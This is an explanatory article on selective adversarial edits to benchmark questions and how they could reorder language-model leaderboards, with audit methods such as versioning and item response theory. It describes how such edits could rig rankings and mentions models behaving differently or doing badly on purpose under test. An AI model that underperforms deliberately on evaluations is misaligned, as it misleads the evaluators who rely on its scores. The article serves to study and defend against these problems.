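| Change to each pixel | Ordinary | 99.6% | 52.1% |
| Change to each pixel | With references | 98.6% | 0.8% |
| Total length | Ordinary | 99.9% | 82.5% |
| Total length | With references | 99.3% | 1.7% |

Protecting ten reference models barely weakened the attack, and it also almost completely protected a model that the search had never used. But the test counts only the chosen wrong label, so the table may understate how often the unseen model gave other wrong labels.

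Nakkiran was responding to Ilyas and colleagues, who had argued that adversarial edits contain real features, meaning patterns that help to predict the label but are too faint for people to notice. They had trained a new classifier on images edited towards a wrong label and relabelled to match, and it still recognised unedited photographs better than chance. When Nakkiran repeated this with ordinary edits, which limit the change to each pixel, the new classifier scored 23.7%, compared with 10% for guessing. With the selective edits it scored 2.5%, so it had learned nothing useful from them about how the labelled objects look. Ilyas and colleagues replied that this result strengthens the link between transfer and real features.

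The two positions are compatible. An edit that uses a real feature tends to transfer because other models have learned the same feature, but one that uses a quirk of a single training run doesn't. A search with reference models can find edits of the second kind.

A toy example in the same article shows how such accidents can arise. Nakkiran trained a network on 10,000 nearly uniform black or white images, about 10% of them mislabelled, until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. Changing each pixel by 0.01 then changed the network's answer on almost every test image, though a simple linear classifier could have withstood changes of 0.9. The network was robust after one pass through the data but became fragile as it memorised the mislabelled images. Another network trained on different mislabelled images would presumably have different weak points.

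### Language models share mistakes more than weaknesses

Language models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on MMLU. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On a second leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed slightly more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Errors in the answer key may explain some of this agreement, since models that choose the right answer are all marked wrong for the same choice when the key is faulty.

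Different models often make similar errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that failed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, although a surprising event would make any group of forecasters err in the same direction.

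Choosing models from different developers reduces shared errors only a little. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. On MMLU-Pro, the correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.40 within a family and 0.38 across families. On an easier mix of benchmarks, it averaged 0.53 within a family and 0.46 across families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, trained simple classifiers to read true-or-false judgements from the internal activations of 15 open models. The correlation between errors fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a different kind of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% within families to 8.9% across them.

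These numbers don't rule out selective edits. They measure which questions the models get wrong in their original wording, and selectivity depends on how the models' answers change when the wording does. Two models can find a question hard for the same reason and still be sensitive to different edits.

The padding experiment by Zhang and colleagues comes closer to measuring this. The padding's effects on individual questions were uncorrelated between models on average, and no pair of models showed a noticeable positive correlation, even though four of the eight models came from OpenAI. The questions that the padding hurt most did overlap slightly. On average, about 17% of one model's worst-hit tenth of MMLU-Pro questions were also in another model's worst-hit tenth, compared with 10% by chance.

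Selective edits would be very easy to find if the correlation between an edit's effects on different models were zero. The correlation is probably higher for edits to the question itself than for padding, because replacing a word can remove information that every model needs, while padding leaves the question intact. In the 2025 experiments, edits found without a reference check usually lowered other models' accuracy too. An experimenter could measure the correlation directly by giving several models the same random edits and comparing the changes in their probabilities for the correct option.

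### What *Fragile Reasoning* adds

Han and colleagues examined models' internal computations to find where such failures begin. In 677 grade-school mathematics problems from the GSM8K benchmark, they changed either the characters' names or the format of the numbers, for example from "$5" to "5 dollars". They counted a flip only when a model's answer went from right to wrong.

| Model | All flips | Changed names | Rewritten numbers | Flips reversed by patching one layer |
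|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 45.1% | 27.3% | 63.1% | 3 of 60 |
| Llama-3-8B | 33.5% | 23.5% | 43.8% | 43 of 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28.8% | 18.2% | 39.6% | 0 of 60 |

The last column comes from a method called activation patching. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and each layer passes a list of numbers for every token to the next. Han and colleagues ran the edited problem, but at one layer they replaced the numbers at the changed tokens with those from the original problem. If the model then gave the right answer, they counted the failure as recoverable at that layer. Most of Llama-3-8B's failures were recoverable at some layer. In the other two models, the failures seem to have spread more widely.

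Recovering an answer this way requires the model's activations on the original problem, so it isn't a practical repair. When Han and colleagues tried lasting changes that don't need the original, such as retraining a few layers or adding a fixed correction to the activations, they recovered at most 12.2% of Llama-3-8B's failures, 7.2% of Qwen2.5-7B's and 5.2% of Mistral-7B's.

The flip rates appear to be shares of all the problems, so Mistral-7B must have solved at least 63% of the original problems with numbers to rewrite, and at most 37% of the rewritten ones. That is a surprisingly large drop from writing "5 dollars" instead of "$5", and part of it could come from how the program extracted the final answers.

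The patching results make it plausible that one edit would change one model's answer and not another's, since the same kind of edit disrupts the three models in different ways internally. But Han and colleagues don't report whether the models failed on the same problems. The flip rates are consistent with every problem that flipped Qwen2.5-7B also flipping another model, in which case none of its flips would be selective. They are also consistent with the three models' flips being independent, in which case Qwen2.5-7B alone would flip on about 10% of the problems.

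The models also ranked in the same order for both kinds of edit, and rewritten numbers caused more flips than changed names in all three. This looks more like a difference in general fragility than a weakness specific to each model. To explain selective edits, researchers would have to patch both the target model and a reference model on the same selective edit and find where the target's processing goes wrong and the reference's recovers.

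### Where selectivity should shrink

No edit can separate two exact copies of a model that run in the same way. Under the linear picture, compressed copies should be almost as hard to separate, since a cosine of 0.99 between the two models' gradients requires an edit seven times as long as usual. Yet DIVA separated image classifiers from their compressed versions on over 92% of photographs. Its limit of eight brightness levels may be many times what an ordinary attack needs. Two models can also have quite different gradients even when their answers are nearly identical.

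Distilled models, which learn to imitate a larger model, should share many of its weaknesses. In *Perturbed examples reveal invariances shared by language models*, Rawal and Toneva (2023) compared BERT with its distilled version, DistilBERT. They searched for edits to film reviews that left BERT's output nearly unchanged, then checked whether DistilBERT ignored them too. DistilBERT ignored synonym substitutions much more reliably than typos, although its accuracy on unedited reviews was only 3.5 percentage points below BERT's. Typos should therefore be more likely than synonyms to make the two models' answers differ. Rawal and Toneva suggest that both models learned to cope with word substitutions because they trained by filling in missing words, while their training text contained few misspellings. If so, distillation preserves a model's responses best on the kinds of text covered in training.

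Rawal and Toneva found that edits that don't affect small models tend not to affect large ones either, but edits that don't affect large models often do affect small ones. Selective attacks should therefore be easier when the target is small and the reference is large. In their experiments within model families, Dubrovsky and colleagues tested only the harder case, with the larger model as the target, and still got drops of 0.10 to 0.16 with BAE and the reference check.

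The evidence points to a modest effect for close relatives in general. The reference check weakened BAE more within the Llama family than across families, as the prediction implies, though a weak reference model may have caused that. The small differences Chen found within and across families suggest that relatives aren't much more alike than other models. *Selective Perturbations as a Diagnostic for Benchmark-Based LLM Comparisons* reports the same broad pattern within the Gemma family as between developers.

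Adding references should make selective edits harder to find, but how much harder depends on what the references share. Nakkiran's ten references reduced the attack's success by only about one percentage point. They were as alike as separately trained models can be, so the small reduction fits the case in which extra references soon stop adding much difficulty. A photograph also gives the attacker thousands of directions to choose from. A word search has far fewer options, so many varied references could stop it.

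Pairwise comparisons may not predict when an edit will affect many models at once. Chen proves that the correlations between pairs of models don't determine how often all the models fail together. Across 67 models, every one failed on 5.2% of a set of mathematics problems, about two and a half times what a standard calculation from the pairwise correlations predicted. Similarly, an edit could look safe for each pair of reference models and still be one of the few that disturb many models at once. It could also look risky for each pair without disturbing many models together.

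Robust training should stop selective edits before it stops ordinary ones. Suppose edits can have a length of at most 1 and the cosine between two models is 0.9. If an ordinary edit needs a length of 0.3, a selective one needs up to 0.69, so both fit within the limit. If robust training doubles the ordinary length to 0.6, ordinary edits still work, but a selective edit may need a length of 1.38, which exceeds the limit. DIVA's results on robustly trained classifiers fit this prediction, since it could still fool them but had low success with selective edits.

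An edit that changes only one of two models' answers should be easier to find when only one of them has had robust training. Tramèr and colleagues found that adversarial training of one network doubled the average distance between the two networks' decision boundaries, from 0.32 to 0.63, although edits five units long still transferred. The MMLU experiments do not test this prediction for language models, because selective edits lowered the accuracy of all three 2026 targets by about 0.4, so none of them can have been robust to rewording.

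### Do selective edits reveal inductive biases?

Dubrovsky and colleagues conclude that selective attacks expose "deep differences in models' inductive biases". An inductive bias is a tendency, built into a model's design or training method, to generalise from the same data in one way rather than another. They suggest the differences may come from how models split text into tokens, what text they learned from, or how much they rely on surface cues.

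An edit can affect one model and not another because the models have different inductive biases. The linear and quadratic models learned from the same images, but their weaknesses differed because only the quadratic model could multiply pixels. Nakkiran's classifiers, however, had the same architecture, data and training method, and so the same inductive bias in the usual sense. They differed only in the randomness of training, but selective edits separated them almost perfectly. A selective edit alone therefore doesn't show that two models have different inductive biases.

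The best evidence for a more systematic effect in language models is that the kinds of edit that affected Qwen3.5-9B differed from those that affected Gemma-3-12B. *Selective Perturbations as a Diagnostic for Benchmark-Based LLM Comparisons* calls the target-specific effect "structured" for this reason. However, the observation comes from manual inspection, and even a structured weakness could come from one training run.

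A direct test would be to train several small language models that differ only in their random starting weights, and several more with a different tokenizer. If edits that change only one model's answer were as easy to find within a group as between groups, they would mostly reflect chance differences in training. If edits made for one model also worked on the others in its group but not on those in the other group, the tokenizer would be a likely cause. The same design could test the effects of training data or architecture, one at a time.

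## Effects on model rankings, and safeguards

A selective edit matters on a leaderboard if it changes the order of the models. The target falls behind a rival when its loss in accuracy exceeds the rival's by more than its original lead. A model that leads by 0.10 stays ahead if it loses 0.17 and the rival loses 0.08, but falls behind if it loses 0.10 and the rival gains 0.01.

### Reversing the order within a model family

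Both of those outcomes occurred when Dubrovsky and colleagues attacked the largest of three Llama-3.2 models. In their experiments within model families, they called an attack selective if a smaller model outscored the larger one afterwards. These are the accuracies for BAE, with the larger model, the target, first in each pair:

| Models | Original | Without the reference check | With the reference check |
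|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.69, 0.59 | 0.52, 0.51 | 0.59, 0.60 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.2-1B | 0.59, 0.45 | 0.42, 0.40 | 0.48, 0.46 |
| Qwen2-7B, Qwen2-1.5B | 0.74, 0.58 | 0.69, 0.51 | 0.58, 0.62 |

With the check, the order reversed in two of the three pairs, by about three questions for Llama and 11 for Qwen. DeepWordBug did not reverse the order in any pair.

Both reversals depend on the smaller model becoming more accurate. If Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2-1.5B had only kept their original accuracy, each would have tied with the larger model. They were reference models, so they may have improved only because the search kept edits that they answered correctly. An unseen model wouldn't have that advantage.

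The 0.69 figure for Qwen2-7B without the check is very probably a copying error, since the same attack gave 0.52 in the main experiment. The check could instead have led the greedy search to a better path, but that would have to account for about 31 questions and wouldn't explain why the two runs without the check differ.

If the true figure is 0.52, the check weakened the attack on Qwen2-7B, as expected. Without the check, the two Qwen models would then have been nearly tied, at 0.52 and 0.51, like the two larger Llama models.

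### Large drops and near-ties

The effects in the 2026 MMLU experiment were large enough to reorder a leaderboard, even without counting the reference models' gains. *Selective Perturbations as a Diagnostic for Benchmark-Based LLM Comparisons* reported a selectivity gap of at least 0.28 against unseen models. A target would therefore fall behind any rival that started less than 0.28 below it and was affected as those unseen models were. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Gemma-3-12B ranks 12th of 23 models, with 71.2% on the original MMLU questions, and Gemma-3-4B ranks 20th with 57.2%, 14 points lower. If selective edits had the same effects on this leaderboard, Gemma-3-12B would fall at least eight places.

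Many leaderboard positions depend on small differences in score. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares two 70-billion-parameter models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks. OpenBuddy leads by seven correct answers out of 5,761. Smaug would take the lead if eight edits each made one of OpenBuddy's correct answers wrong without lowering Smaug's score. An attacker would need to edit only 0.14% of the questions, so they could search the whole benchmark for edits that work and use only the least noticeable ones.

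An attacker might be able to favour one model by reordering the answer options, without changing any wording. Luo and colleagues also compare two versions of Mistral-7B that scored almost the same on 250 questions about humorous misspellings of names. One version did about 30 percentage points better than the other when the correct option was A, and about 35 points worse when it was C. If the models' preferences for certain letters caused this, moving correct answers from C to A would favour that version.

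### Reordering by edits aimed at no model

Ordinary rewording can also change rankings, so a changed ranking alone isn't evidence of an attack. The size of the change depends on how close the models' scores are and how similarly the models react to the rewording.

In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, replacing words with synonyms lowered MMLU accuracy by an average of 7.7 percentage points, but the order of the 23 models hardly changed. In the published scores, only two of the 253 pairs clearly swapped places. Gemma-3-4B overtook Llama-3.2-3B, and GPT-4.1-mini overtook GPT-OSS-20b. Kendall's τ, which is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order, was 0.98.

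Rankings were less stable on SQuAD, which asks questions about Wikipedia passages, and AMEGA, which tests clinical advice. On these two benchmarks, τ was between 0.87 and 0.93, although scores fell less than on MMLU. A τ of 0.87 means about 16 of the 253 pairs of models swapped places. GPT-4.1-Nano fell from 8th to 12th on SQuAD after synonym replacement, and GPT-OSS-120b rose from 14th to 9th after changes to sentence structure. Close scores probably explain much of this reordering. On AMEGA, 18 of the 23 models scored between 30 and 40 out of 50, so small changes could reorder them.

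*Benchmark Scores Rank Methods, Not Capabilities* (Paul) also found that rankings stayed mostly the same when questions were reworded, with τ above 0.9 across 264,761 paraphrased questions. But models can differ greatly in robustness even when their rankings are stable. Two models that both scored 100% differed about fortyfold in their sensitivity to paraphrases.

Romanou and colleagues found more reordering in *Brittlebench*, where a single type of edit changed the order of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. Some of these changes were small, since a single swap between neighbouring models counts. Adding quotation marks or line breaks around the prompt had the largest effect. For prompts without worked examples, these edits lowered the average rank correlation with the original order to between 0.63 and 0.67, about the same as moving one of the six models three places.

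They also estimated how much of the variation in each model's right and wrong answers came from the edits rather than from differences between questions. If a model answers a question correctly in a share *p* of its versions, the variance within that question is *p*(1 − *p*), which is zero if the model is always right or always wrong and 0.25 if it is right half the time. Averaged over the questions, this within-question variance was about half of the total variance for most of the open-weight models and over a quarter for the commercial ones.

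The calculation is for one model at a time, so it doesn't show that rewording causes half of the differences between models. If all the models are equally sensitive, their order may not change at all. The edits also included typos, padding and added text. Paraphrasing alone lowered accuracy by an average of no more than 1.2 percentage points for seven of the eight models, and by 5.7 points for GPT-5 with minimal reasoning.

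Changes to a benchmark's format can affect rankings more than changes to its wording. In *When Benchmarks are Targets*, Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024) kept MMLU's questions but changed the order of the options, the symbols that label them, or the scoring method. Some of the 11 models moved by up to eight places. Yi-6B fell from third to seventh or eighth when rare symbols replaced A to D, or when the scoring method showed it one option at a time. Mistral-7B and Llama-2-7B never moved more than two places. Alzahrani and colleagues suggest that Yi-6B may have overfitted to the benchmark's style, but they couldn't check because its training data isn't public.

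### Diagnosing a ranking and rigging one

Researchers can use selective edits to find out what a ranking depends on. If they publish the edits beside the original questions and report both scores, readers can see whether a model's lead disappears when, for example, near-synonyms replace a few words. The 2026 paper presents its edits as this kind of diagnostic. *How Robust are Model Rankings* (2021), which had a similar aim, probed rankings by attacking leaderboards. It found that better models don't always rank higher and proposed weighting questions by difficulty.

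Someone who wants to rig a ranking can use the same edits, replacing the original questions with the edited versions and presenting the results as an ordinary test. This requires control over the models' inputs. A benchmark's maintainer has that control, as does a company that runs its own comparison with competitors, but a developer who only submits a model to someone else's leaderboard does not.

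There appears to be no documented case of anyone using selective edits to push a competitor down a public leaderboard. Dubrovsky and colleagues discuss it only as a risk that could distort government policy or decisions about which model to buy. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because a few odd words in a benchmark can easily pass for careless writing.

A benchmark can also unintentionally put particular models at a disadvantage. Some publishers make a benchmark harder by removing questions that too many models in a panel answer correctly. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, shows why this can penalise the models in the panel. Suppose the panel has four models, including model A, and a question stays only if fewer than two of them answer it correctly. When exactly one of the other three is right, the question stays only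 if A is wrong.

*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) found that when questions were filtered using a pretrained model, models built from it fell several places in the ranking, unless they were already among the weakest.

An attacker could shift model rankings by choosing questions instead of editing them. Li describes a study in which choosing questions by two features turned a near-tie between Llama-based and Qwen-based models into a gap of six to eleven points, in either direction. A safeguard that checks only for changed wording would not detect this.

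### Version records and private questions

Dubrovsky and colleagues recommend versioned benchmarks together with independent audits. If a publisher numbers every version of a benchmark and keeps the old ones public, anyone can compare two versions word by word and find the edits. Evaluators would also have to publish their full prompts, because an edit to the instruction doesn't appear in the question file. Comparing versions can't identify a question that was already selective when it was first released.

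The record should also explain how the publisher chose the questions and name any models that helped to filter them. Li audited ten widely used benchmarks, mostly for recommendation, search and predicting links in databases, and found that the documentation for five didn't fully describe what each benchmark had left out.

Dubrovsky and colleagues also suggest drawing questions at random from a pool that the publisher regularly refreshes. If the pool is private, outsiders can't search for edits to its questions. An insider who writes the questions still can, and secrecy makes the insider's edits harder for others to find. The publisher could reduce that problem by releasing each set of questions after retiring it.

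### Several wordings per question

Suppose a selective wording lowers the target model's score by 0.38 more than an ordinary wording does. Averaging the score over five wordings of each question, only one of them selective, reduces that extra drop to 0.076. This works only if the attacker doesn't write the other four, so an independent party should produce the wordings or choose among them at random.

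Using more wordings also makes an honest score more precise, but with diminishing returns. For example, if a model has an accuracy of 0.75 and wording accounts for half of the variance in its answers, using five independent wordings of each of 285 questions would lower the standard error from 0.026 to 0.020. An unlimited number of wordings would lower it only to 0.018, because the choice of questions would still add error.

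In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) word each question several ways and discard the wordings that give inconsistent results. They tested 20 models on the 80 open-ended questions of MT-Bench, using each question's original wording and four paraphrases. A judge model compared every pair of answers. Sometimes its verdicts formed a cycle, in which model A beat B, B beat C, and C beat A, so no ranking could fit them all.

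Huang and colleagues counted the cycles of three or four models for each wording. In each subject category, they kept the 25 wordings with the fewest cycles out of 50, and ranked the models from repeated samples of these. The ranking method gives each model a strength score that predicts how often it beats each of the others. They then measured the distance from the ranking on Arena, a public leaderboard, where 0 means the same order and 1 the reverse:

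| Method | GPT-5 as judge | M-Prometheus-14B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| One wording per question | 0.073 | 0.095 |
| Five wordings, no filter | 0.068 | 0.083 |
| Five wordings, with the filter | 0.056 | 0.070 |

The filter gave the best average with both judges, though it beat the unfiltered version in only five of the eight categories. But it is meant to remove inconsistent verdicts, and it could make rigging easier. If a selective wording makes W lose to every other model, W can't be part of a cycle, because every model in a cycle must beat another. The rigged wording will therefore tend to produce fewer cycles than an unrigged one, so the filter is more likely to keep it.

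### Comparing each model's drop

An auditor who has the original questions can test many models on the original and perturbed versions and look for one whose score drops unusually far. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, the 18 models that started above 60% on MMLU lost between 7.6 and 10.2 percentage points after synonym replacement, so a model that lost 38 points would stand out.

A small attack would not stand out in a comparison of the models' score drops. An extra loss of one point could fall within the normal range, and eight questions out of 5,761 amount to only 0.14 points. When two models are nearly tied, the auditor would do better to read the questions on which their results changed. Even a fairly large attack is harder to detect on a benchmark with few questions, because chance has more effect on each model's drop.

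### Failures that don't fit a model's overall score

Item response theory, a set of statistical methods from educational testing, can help even when the original questions aren't available. It uses many models' results to estimate each model's ability and each question's difficulty. These estimates give the probability that a given model answers a given question correctly. A person-fit statistic measures how unlikely a model's pattern of right and wrong answers is, given its ability.

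Suppose a test has ten questions, and models of a certain ability have a 90% chance of answering each of four easy ones correctly, 60% for each of two medium ones and 30% for each of four hard ones. Two models score six, the expected total, but one fails the four hard questions and the other fails the four easy ones. The second pattern is about 190,000 times less likely than the first, so the second model deserves a closer look even though its total is normal.

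Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, used such a statistic to detect models that behave differently during a test. They instructed models to be especially cautious on only some items in a safety benchmark. The statistic caught at least 80% of these cases at a threshold that also flagged 10% of ordinary models. On a leaderboard of 23 models, that rate would mean about two false alarms.

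The method also needs results from many models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 192, and their estimates were still unstable until they added statistical assumptions that limited extreme values. A leaderboard with a dozen models would have far too few. Weak models cause further false alarms. *Measuring Competency, Not Performance* (2025), which applies item response theory to medical benchmarks, found that weak models were more likely to have unusual patterns of answers, often because they had answered a few very hard questions correctly.

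Selective edits may be harder to detect than the ten-question example suggests, because they are easiest to produce on questions where the target is already unsure of its answer. If the target had a 60% chance of answering each of those questions correctly, wrong answers aren't surprising.

Luo and colleagues use a method that can help to find the questions responsible. It places 1,348 models and 5,761 questions on a map, and gives a model a lower chance of success on questions that are farther away:

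log-odds of a correct answer = model's overall level + question's easiness − distance between them.

If a model has a 73% chance of answering a question correctly, moving the question one unit farther from it lowers the chance to 50%. A group of edited questions that was far from W but close to its competitors would be suspicious. However, questions also formed groups for innocent reasons, as in a task about following directions, where those with the answer "Yes" were grouped separately from those with the answer "No". When Luo and colleagues removed the estimated effect of which answer was correct, two models whose totals had differed by 14 questions moved hundreds of places in the ranking, in opposite directions.

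A publisher could also rescore the models using only questions that work similarly for different model families. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) tests this on pairs of models within one percentage point of each other and compares the results with 1,000 random selections of similar questions. Li reports that these near-tied models swapped places more often than under the random selections, but the overall ranking changed little. Rescoring could remove questions that someone had chosen or edited to hurt one family, but it could also remove questions that measure a real difference in skill.

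None of these statistics can identify the cause of an unusual result. W may have failed easy questions because someone edited them, because it lacks a particular skill, or because it deliberately did badly. The auditor can test for the first cause by rewording the suspicious questions in several ordinary ways and running W and its competitors on the new versions. If W's accuracy recovers and its competitors' stays the same, the published wording was probably responsible.
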